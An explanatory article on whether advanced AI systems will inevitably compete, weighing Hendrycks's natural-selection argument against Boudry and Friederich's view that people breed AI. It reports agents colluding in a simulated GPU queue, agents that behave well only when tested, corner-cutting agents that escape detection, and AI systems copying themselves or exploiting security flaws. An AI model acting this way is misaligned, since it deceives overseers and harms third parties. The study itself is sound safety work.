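# Whether advanced AI systems will inevitably compete, and what that means for safety

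## What it means for AI systems to compete

Two parties compete for a limited resource when one's gain leaves less for the other. Competition doesn't require intent, so trees compete for light just as companies compete for customers. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to compete too. The strongest form of the claim is that these systems will compete with one another for computing power, money and influence whatever their makers intend, and that humans will lose control as a result. The claim mostly concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, software or other systems.

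How competition between AI systems could lead to a loss of control depends partly on what "control" means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This can happen because an AI system works to undermine its overseers, but it can also happen by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a group of agents automatically compete for resources and drain energy supplies or financial liquidity before people can intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which people are in control when they can set goals and reliably achieve them. People can then lose control without any AI system gaining it, so competition could do damage without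 anything resembling a machine takeover.

The evolutionary version of the worry appeared in print as early as June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, to levers, steam engines and pocket watches, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He also imagined rivalry among machines, suggesting that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Yet he observed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and that machines depend entirely on people to reproduce. Both observations weaken the case for alarm, and people still argue over them when they debate whether AI systems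 evolve or are bred by humans. Butler nevertheless called for every machine to be destroyed. Gruetzemacher notes that Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, later cited *Erewhon* when writing about machines escaping control.

### Three layers of competition

"AI competition" can refer to competition among companies and states, among agents working for their users, or among AI systems pursuing their own ends. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

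Competition over AI can mean competition between the human organisations, such as companies and states, that are trying to build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) analyse the contest between the United States and China as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Some people believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly competent humans at most cognitive tasks, could dominate the world. This belief can set off a race whether or not it is true. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI because each side skimps on safety. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far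 beyond human ability. If they are right, this competition is driven partly by one side's assumptions about the other.

Agents compete on behalf of users whenever the users want incompatible things. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic set up a week-long classified marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with its Claude models representing both buyers and sellers. The 69 participants' agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in all, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Sellers with an agent built on the stronger model, Opus, earned an average of $2.68 more per item than sellers with the weaker Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Participants with the weaker agent did not clearly notice the disadvantage. The sums were trivial and the sample was one office, but the agents did compete, and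 they did so in pursuit of their users' goals. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since consulted law firms on how an advocate can defend a client without crushing the other side.

Making AI agents more obedient would not end this kind of competition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents can serve their users faithfully and still clash, because their users want different things. They imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. This suits the user but keeps other people from booking those tables.

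In the strongest form of the claim, AI systems compete to achieve goals that no user or developer assigned to them. Training might produce such goals by accident, or selection might favour them. They need not include hostility to people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that two AGIs, both aligned with human interests, might fight each other over slight differences in their goals or over a resource that only one can have, but it leaves the case to future research.

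Evidence about one layer does not carry over to another without further argument. For example, hard bargaining between two shopping agents is little evidence of whether either would seek computing power if no one had given it a task. Competition at one layer may still lead to competition at another. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, for instance, Hendrycks (2023) expects rivalry among corporations and militaries to lead them to deploy power-seeking AI agents.

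### What there is to compete for

Most lists of resources that AI systems might compete for put computing power first, since AI systems need it to run and developers need it to train new ones. It is scarce even inside a single rich company. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes how Google divides several hundred thousand machine-learning chips among its own teams through an internal market. Chips need energy, and money buys both. Users matter because they bring in money and give an AI system's owners a reason to keep it running.

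Permissions are easier to overlook, but an agent with a budget and a shopping list cannot buy anything from a shop that blocks it. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that retailers may not want agents on their sites, even though consumers seem to like sending them there. Agents also need permission to use accounts, databases and other software. The most extensive permissions would give them influence over decisions. Hendrycks imagines companies handing agents their bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

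The supply of chips and electricity can grow, so rivals for them may both end up with more. Rendall and colleagues allow that AI-driven growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. But only one party can have the final say over a decision, however abundant other goods become.

### Competition, conflict and collusion

Suppose two firms each use an AI purchasing agent to book the same thousand data-center chips for a weekend, and only one firm can have them all. If the agents bid, the higher bid wins, and the losing firm trains its model the following weekend, then the agents have competed and nothing has gone wrong.

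Conflict is competition by means that destroy value, such as sabotage, theft or force. One agent might flood the booking system with false reservations to keep the other out, leaving some of the chips idle all weekend, or it might corrupt the other firm's training run. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome among parties with partly different goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. By their definition, an overfished lake is a conflict even if no fisherman sabotaged another. Under either definition, conflict wastes something, and both sides have a reason to bargain when they could avoid that waste.

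The two agents might also collude. Collusion is cooperation among AI systems at the expense of the people they serve or of third parties. For example, the agents could agree that one will stay out of the auction this weekend and the other will stay out next weekend, so that each firm gets its chips at the minimum price and the data center's owner earns less. If they instead split the weekend and paid the full rate, their cooperation would be harmless and probably useful. Outside observers have difficulty telling collusion from harmless cooperation, and *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists the boundary between them as an open problem.

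Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a simulation close to this example. Several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and could pay a fee to change the order of the queue. Pairs of agents sometimes colluded, fast-tracking each other's jobs and delaying everyone else's, though no one had instructed them to. The collusion involved no sabotage. Warnings to behave fairly often failed to prevent such strategies. The experimenters had built a queue that could be manipulated, so the result concerns what agents do when the rules allow manipulation.

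### Multipolar worlds and singletons

Competition requires at least two parties, but some people expect that there will eventually be only one. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its rule and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

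The alternative is a multipolar world, which has several advanced AI systems or AI-backed powers, none of which can dictate to the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on life after AGI, distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AI systems, where each must consider what particular rivals will do, from a vast population in which no single system has much influence. Game theory suits the oligopoly, while economics and evolutionary theory suit the vast population. An argument about competition in one may not apply to the other.

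In Bostrom's account, a singleton could still contain a huge variety of agents competing for their own goals, as firms do in a liberal state. But it would set the terms of their competition and could deliberately change which traits lead to success, so Bostrom saw it as a possible cure for arms races and for evolution in directions nobody wants. The drawback is that a singleton concentrates risk, because if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation.

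Which world is more likely depends heavily on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. A leading system can leave its rivals behind through self-improvement only if its capability doubles in much less time than they need to catch up. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* put the time to train a successor at three to six months, which seemed common in January 2026. At that pace, a developer with a six-month lead would complete one or two rounds of improvement before the next developer began the same process, too few to pull far ahead. For reasons like this, the essay leans weakly towards thinking that very fast self-improvement is unlikely, though it concedes that AI systems might learn to improve without full retraining and that a leader could use cyberattacks to cripple its competitors. Bostrom, writing two decades earlier, thought an eventual singleton more likely than not. The two judgements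 are compatible because a long multipolar period could come first, and the claim about competition requires only that.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The claim that competition is inevitable may mean that it follows from the nature of capable agents. The argument is that more resources help with almost any goal, so any two capable agents with different goals will eventually get in each other's way. This is the most demanding reading, and one clear case of a capable agent that takes only what its task needs would refute it.

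The claim may instead be about populations. If AI systems vary, pass their traits on to successors, and differ in how many successors they leave, then the traits that lead to more successors will spread. No individual system has to be competitive at first. Finding a modest, easily satisfied agent doesn't refute the claim, because the prediction is that such agents will become rare. A critic has to show that these conditions do not hold for AI, or that the traits that spread are harmless.

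The weakest reading of the claim that AI systems will inevitably compete is that competition will happen unless someone prevents it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on how bad each expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to be, which leads to four possible situations. In the first, both states do best to pause. In the second, a race is the only stable outcome. In the third, the obstacle is coordination, and in the fourth, the leader and the follower face different incentives. Whether a race is inevitable therefore depends on which situation the states are in, and new evidence about the danger could change that. This reading is the hopeful one for policy, because people can still stop competition that arises by default. If competition were rooted in agency itself, they could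 only manage it or choose not to build such agents.

### Five views of the claim

Five views run through the debate, and they need different things from the word "inevitable".

- Natural selection will make AI systems compete, because variants that win resources and copies at others' expense will displace the rest; this has to hold only of populations under selection.
- People breed AI systems and decide which ones to copy, so they can select against rivalry as dog breeders select against aggression, and competition is at most a default that they can override.
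- Scarce resources make rivals of AI systems with different goals, with or without evolution, which has to be true of capable agents as such.
- Capable AI systems would make deals, or even merge, instead of fighting, so that inevitable competition would not bring inevitable conflict.
- Competing companies and states are enough to erode human control even if no AI system ever seeks anything for itself, and for this it suffices that their rivalry continues by default.

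## The case that natural selection will make AI systems compete

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, considers a population of AI agents in which some leave more copies than others, whereas most arguments that AI could become dangerous start from the goals of a single system. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people would otherwise use to shape AI systems. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will be selfish even if nobody designed them to be.

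Hendrycks uses a speculative story to illustrate how dangerous AI systems could spread without anyone wanting them. Companies give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and side-constraints, such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agents may rarely break the law, but they can do so whenever it would help them and nobody would notice, so they outperform agents that never would. Rival companies then copy the more successful design. Meanwhile, supervisors who have gone months without finding an error stop checking.

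### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions for natural selection in 1970. They are variation in traits, retention of those traits in later individuals, and differential fitness, meaning that some variants leave more successors than others. These conditions don't require genes, or even life, so they can apply to anything that people copy and modify. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers that worked better, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to a competitor.

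AI agents already vary, and Hendrycks expects this to continue because users need different things. A military, a retailer and a person who wants a secretary would each adapt a general model to their own work. Variety is also useful because several models together usually give more accurate answers than one, and a mixed population is less likely to fail all at once. There would be no variation if a single system gained control before others existed, but Hendrycks thinks it is more likely that there will be many useful AI systems.

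Hendrycks's retention condition requires only that each generation resemble the last, not that anything reproduce. AI systems meet it easily because developers can copy software exactly, and even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse an architecture, data and training methods that worked for its predecessors. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports Hendrycks with simulations of populations that evolve although their members never reproduce. But musical genres and car designs, which are both in Hendrycks's table of things that evolve, also meet the condition, so meeting it is not a sign of danger.

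Agents will differ in fitness because people will adopt and copy the more accurate or cheaper ones more often. Hendrycks adds a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that a trait be part of the reason agents with it have more successors. Suppose that all the agents that cut corners come from the company with the best sales staff. If they spread only because of the sales staff, this would not be selection for cutting corners.

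### The Price equation

Hendrycks justifies the three conditions by the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks does not write it out, but its usual form is:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is one agent's value for the trait. In the example below, it is 1 if the agent cuts corners and 0 if it keeps the rules.
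- Z is the average of z across the population, which here is the share of agents that cut corners. ΔZ is the change in that share over one period.
- w is one agent's fitness, the number of copies it leaves after one period, including itself if it is still running. W is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which equals the average of w × z minus W × Z. It is positive when agents with the trait leave more copies than agents without it.
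- Δz is the average trait of an agent's copies minus the agent's own trait. E means the average across the population, so E(w × Δz) captures changes that happen during copying.

Suppose 10 of 100 agents cut corners and the other 90 follow the rules. Each period, the corner-cutters leave an average of 1.2 copies each and the rule-followers leave 1. Average fitness W is (10 × 1.2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.02. The average of w × z is 0.12 and W × Z is 0.102, so the covariance is 0.018. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero. Dividing the covariance by W gives a change of about 0.018, so the corner-cutters' share rises from 10% to about 11.8%. Counting the agents directly gives the same answer, since 12 of the 102 now cut corners.

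The ratio of corner-cutters to rule-keepers grows by a fifth each period, so the corner-cutters' share passes half in the 13th period and 90% in the 25th. If each period is the three to six months that developers commonly needed to train a successor in early 2026, the corner-cutters become a majority in roughly three to six and a half years. If agents copy themselves daily, this takes less than two weeks. Because the time depends on the length of a period, Hendrycks counts generations rather than years when he compares AI with biology.

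The example also shows that selection can occur without competition. After 13 periods there are about 107 corner-cutters, but still 90 rule-keepers, and none has lost anything. If there are only enough chips to run 100 agents, however, only about 46 rule-keepers remain. Selection therefore involves competition only when something agents need to run or spread is in limited supply.

People can intervene through the second term. If developers found and corrected 15% of the corner-cutters' copies each period, that term would be −0.018, which would cancel the covariance and hold the share at 10%. If they corrected more than one copy in six, the corner-cutters would eventually die out. In this example, developers can succeed without perfect control, but they need to recognise corner-cutting and be willing to give up the advantage it brings.

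### Why selection might favour selfish traits

Lions show how natural selection can favor harmful behavior. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered. A male that cared for every cub would have fewer of his own, so any gene that made him do so would become rarer, without any lion having to understand why.

Hendrycks expects some AI traits to spread for similar reasons. Owners are more likely to keep an agent that is deeply embedded in their daily operations than one they can easily remove. They may also prefer an agent that tells them what they expect to hear, especially if they can't check its answers. An agent that acquires more money or influence can do more for its owner, which gives other people a reason to adopt it. In the extreme case, agents can rewrite their own goals, and those that value only their own propagation,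 which Hendrycks calls "fitness maximizers", outcompete the rest.

Punishing selfish behaviour may not remove it. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that people with predatory tendencies usually restrain themselves when others might punish them, but still pass those tendencies on to their children. Volkswagen similarly installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests. An AI agent that could recognise a test might also behave well only while being tested. Testing would then select against the corner-cutting that people can detect, while hidden corner-cutting would keep its advantage.

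How quickly such traits spread depends on the strength of selection. Hendrycks expects strong selection if AI systems adapt rapidly, if many kinds exist, or if economic or international competition is intense. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares later systems with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning, in which a system learns from examples or practice, and gained performance but lost much of their ability to understand what the system does. This history shows developers giving up transparency to get better results, but it is weaker evidence that selfish traits will spread, since an opaque system can be harmless.

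### Why the sources of altruism may not protect people

Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a colony. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would work better among AI systems than between AI systems and people.

One of these mechanisms is direct reciprocity, in which one individual helps another and expects help in return. In indirect reciprocity, the helper gains a good reputation and receives help from others. Both depend on people having something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with them, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. By his own account, though, reciprocity could protect people as long as they control things that AI systems need.

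Kin selection favours helping relatives because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the loss to the helper. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the error doesn't change his conclusion. For an AI system and a person, r is close to zero, so selection would not favour helping even if a small loss to the AI system brought the person a large benefit. For two copies of the same model, r is close to one, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the loss.

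Group selection can favour self-sacrifice if groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. It would protect people only if mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Hendrycks doubts they would once AI systems surpass people at every cognitive task. He also notes that group selection can worsen relations between groups. For example, chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards other troops.

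Some people also hope that more intelligent AI systems will be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems that know them act on them. He accepts that all three conditions may hold, but considers it foolish to stake humanity's future on them.

If Hendrycks is right about these mechanisms, they complicate the claim that AI systems will compete. Copies of the same model might cooperate closely, leaving most of the rivalry between unrelated families of models. He writes in an appendix that an agent may have more reason to compete with agents whose information differs from its own. If millions of agents ran on three or four models, there might then be much less rivalry than you would expect from the number of agents. But this depends on what people copy. If they keep the same model and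 select among sets of instructions, two agents running on that model could still be rivals, because if one set of instructions succeeded, it would displace the other.

### Why some safe AI systems may not be enough

Suppose one developer builds an agent that never deceives anyone or cuts corners, like the 90 rule-keepers in the example of 100 agents. Another developer could still build an agent that cuts corners, and customers could still choose it. Hendrycks argues that selecting against selfishness can make a developer's agents less fit, so that the most careful developers lose influence over what the population becomes. He therefore sees little practical difference between natural selection and deliberate choice under competitive pressure. Critics who compare AI development to animal breeding reject this inference.

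Waiting until a problem appears may not work either. Once companies depend on an agent, replacing it becomes expensive, and nobody wants to pay for it alone. Hendrycks compares this to the internet, which was not designed with security in mind and which nobody can now shut down and rebuild.

The argument depends on safety making agents less competitive. If the safest agents also perform best, or if buyers will pay more for them, they will become more common. In another of Hendrycks's stories, a trustworthy laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and makes it safe. It sells the algorithm cheaply enough to discourage anyone else from building a rival, so its intentions shape nearly all human-level AI agents. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable. His critics need to show that safe agents can win, as they do in this story, without everyone agreeing to build them.

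### Breeders and ecosystems

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, made a more conditional version of the evolutionary case in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* (*PNAS*, April 2026). They ask when AI systems become able to evolve, and whether this could begin a major transition, the biologists' term for a rare reorganisation of life. Their answer depends on the difference between a "breeder" scenario and an "ecosystem" scenario.

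In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Computer scientists have worked this way since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes more recent examples from the paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt apply the method to the instructions people give language models. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas in machine learning.

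In the ecosystem scenario, variants spread because they are good at spreading in their environment, not because they meet a standard someone has set. Tom Ray created a small, confined version of this more than thirty years ago with Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. He predicted that "freely evolving creatures will discover means of mutual exploitation", and they did. Ray had not programmed any of the strategies that followed. Some programs evolved into parasites, which lacked some of the code needed for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

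Some systems don't fit clearly into either scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes an AI agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version, which may then become the parent of others. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI Needs Operational Risk Thresholds*, accept the distinction but argue that regulators can't use it until someone defines measurable thresholds.

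### Inherited learning and borrowed code

AI systems can inherit what their predecessors acquired, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he builds at the forge. After a developer trains a model to do a new task, every copy of the updated model can do it too. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Developers can also store improvements in adapters, small sets of additional parameters, and merge models that have learned different things. *Instrumental succession* extends the comparison to the first stage of training, in which patterns common in people's writing become part of the model.

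AI systems could also borrow working code from unrelated systems, much as bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria. A language model has access to large libraries of public software and can reason about which code would be useful, so it doesn't have to rely on random changes. In the example of 100 agents, suppose that 5% of the rule-keepers' copies adopt the corner-cutters' method during a period. The second term of the Price equation then becomes positive, and the corner-cutters' share reaches 16.2% after one period instead of 11.8%. Rapid copying could also help people, because a developer who finds a way to prevent corner-cutting can give it to many agents at once.

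### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues call artificial general intelligence an "arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They think a more important milestone may be when AI systems become complex enough to evolve further complexity. A system does not have to outthink people to harm them. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that developed oxygen-producing photosynthesis, transformed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. AI systems use resources that people also need, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that are vital to human survival.

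These cases show that harm does not require intelligence, but they are little help in estimating how soon evolving software could cause harm. Rabies evolved in its hosts over a long period. A program that has just gained the ability to copy itself has no such history, though borrowed code and inherited learning might partly make up for that.

Trying to control a population can also select for the members that escape control. When doctors use an antibiotic that kills most but not all of a bacterial population, the survivors tend to be resistant, and their descendants take over. Müller and colleagues expect the same of any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing. They see another problem even when people remain in charge of breeding. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helped the organism escape human management. AI developers, however,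 select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them.

The April paper rated the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. It noted that work on open-ended self-improvement remained in confined test environments, and said that known agents could not fully self-replicate. People still supplied the maintenance that AI systems needed. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They did not attribute these abilities to evolution, but argued that they could allow the ecosystem scenario to begin.

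### Which traits selection favours

Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection occurs, but not which traits it favours. In the example of 100 agents, suppose customers notice corner-cutting and drop some of the agents responsible, so that corner-cutters leave 0.8 copies per period instead of 1.2. There is still variation, retention and differential fitness, but the corner-cutters' share falls from 10% to 8.2% in the first period. The Price equation applies equally well to both cases.

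Hendrycks concludes that the basic conditions guarantee natural selection, so the only remaining question is how intense it will be. But stronger selection would be welcome for some of the examples in his table, such as scientific theories, which spread when they are more accurate, and legal systems, which he says tend to survive when they are fairer and more efficient.

Experiments with digital organisms also show how much depends on the environment. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida, a platform whose self-copying programs meet the requirements for evolution and compete for memory and processor time, as Tierra's did. But Avida gives each program a protected area of memory, and experimenters can reward programs for performing logic tasks, which the programs then evolve to perform. Parasites and hosts have still evolved against each other in Avida,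 but the experimenters could change which abilities helped a program spread.

The word "selfish" can hide this gap in the argument. Any trait that selection favours helps its own information to spread, so that part of the definition is automatically true, but the claim that it spreads at others' expense needs separate evidence. Hendrycks applies the word to an AI system that pretends to share human goals until it becomes powerful, to one that automates a task and leaves people without work, and to technologies that addict their users. All of these may do harm, but only the first involves an AI system working against the people who oversee it. He also acknowledges that evolutionary selfishness doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself. An agent might spread more widely by giving resources to its successors or sacrificing itself for its copies.

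Hendrycks therefore has to show that the environments in which AI agents spread will reward deception, resistance to shutdown and power-seeking more than reliability. His best reason for expecting this is that an agent willing to break a rule has an option that a more scrupulous agent lacks, but that option is useful only where the agent can expect to escape the consequences. Boudry likewise argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

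## The case that people breed AI systems and can keep rivalry out

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks by comparing AI systems to dogs. Dogs vary in temperament, pass it on and leave unequal numbers of offspring, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Yet owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from breeding, and such selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are also domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

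The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a simpler version of the argument in 2019. They saw no reason to expect AI systems to have a human-like drive for dominance, because these systems, unlike people, would not be products of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so they can't rely on this argument and have to show that selection can occur without producing selfishness.

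### Darwinian spaces

In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that natural selection comes in degrees. He placed populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithful copying is, how smoothly success changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Typical cases have plenty of variation and accurate but imperfect copying. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which spread without mutating.

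AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection. Mutations in animals and plants are copying errors, and cells make at most about one per ten billion DNA letters in each generation. Computers can copy a model exactly, and developers can create variants with some idea of what each change will do. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly makes small changes to what already exists. Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents, but AI companies borrow freely from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as this borrowing mixes the lines of descent.

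These differences weaken the analogy with wild animals, but they don't make AI systems harmless. In the example of 100 agents, borrowing made corner-cutting spread faster, and a developer could design a more ruthless agent in a single step. But Boudry and Friederich put most weight on whether an intelligent being does the selecting. Plant breeders sometimes bombard genes with radiation to cause random mutations, but they still choose which plants to keep.

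### Two senses of selection

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own have gone feral. Feral AI would likewise copy itself and persist without human supervision.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift" between two meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks shows that AI systems will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which covers poodles as well as wolves, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors. He explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's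 conditions hold either way, but point out that predicting an animal's temperament requires knowing what its breeder selected for.

They make a similar point about the word "selfish". People's fondness for floppy ears already explains the cocker spaniel, so it adds nothing to describe the breed's genes as manipulating people into copying them by producing floppy ears. Bryson, in *Engineering and Responsibility*, goes further and objects to applying any biological metaphor to engineered systems. She argues that engineers have a different kind of responsibility for what they build than people have towards true evolution.

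The charge of a semantic shift holds against anyone who infers that AI systems will resemble wild animals simply because they undergo selection. It is weaker against Hendrycks's story about companies that tell their agents not to get caught breaking the law, because he identifies the breeders and explains what they would choose. Darwin distinguished "methodical selection", in which breeders have a goal, from "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. A company that keeps whichever agent earns the most, without asking how, is practising unconscious selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition among companies could produce AI systems that no company intended, so they still have to show that the market would reward safe systems.

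### Competition among breeders

AI has many breeders with different aims. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues object that even if a developer selects for docility, a social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry replies that domestication has usually been decentralised. Thousands of people with their own preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and he thinks such a variety of preferences makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He adds that if criminals breed an agent for attack, the harm comes from their intentions, just as addictive cigarettes came from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

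This reply explains who would be to blame, but an agent that a criminal made aggressive would be just as dangerous as one that became aggressive through blind selection. The difference also matters little to the claim that AI systems will compete.

Boudry and Friederich's main evidence that markets can favour safety comes from aviation. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the costly legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulation and better engineering have also made flying safer.

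An air crash, however, kills the airline's own customers, and the public learns of it. If an AI purchasing agent cheats a supplier, its owner profits and may never learn how. Aviation is therefore a good model for AI systems that fail their users, but not for those that serve their users at other people's expense.

Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear energy. Early critics predicted that competition among providers would erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. This is good evidence that a risky technology can become safer in a competitive economy. But they also mention analysts who think that safety rules became excessive and held the industry back. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames excessive caution about nuclear energy for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution.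 If he is right, a safe technology lost ground to a much deadlier one. So regulators can make a technology safe without making it competitive, and Hendrycks worries that safe AI agents will be outcompeted.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. Reactor engineers can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in countless ways. Engineers also understand how a reactor works, but deep learning systems are largely opaque even to their makers. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses will face many tests and rules, and that breeders worked successfully for centuries without understanding genetics. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but they don't see either difference between AI and earlier technologies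 as a reason to expect AI systems to be selfish.

Competition may already be making AI systems safer. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests. Those scores are less reassuring if the tests miss serious problems.

### How many corner-cutters people have to catch

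In the example of 100 agents, each corner-cutter leaves 1.2 copies per period. Corner-cutting therefore dies out if people correct more than one in six of those copies, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The same threshold applies if the people operating the agents delete the corner-cutters they catch. If they catch one in four, the 10 corner-cutters become 9 after one period, but if they catch only one in ten, the number rises to almost 11 and keeps growing.

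The operators have to catch a larger share of corner-cutters when cutting corners produces more copies. If corner-cutters left twice as many copies as rule-keepers, the operators would need to remove more than half of them each period, and if they left ten times as many, more than nine in ten.

Hendrycks and his critics can both accept this arithmetic, so their dispute is largely about detection. Boudry and Friederich expect people to try to weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Catching one in six doesn't sound difficult, but some corner-cutters may be harder to catch than others. Suppose 8 of the 10 behave the same whether or not they're being tested, and operators catch 30% of these each period. The other 2 happen to behave well during tests, so operators catch only 5% of them each period.

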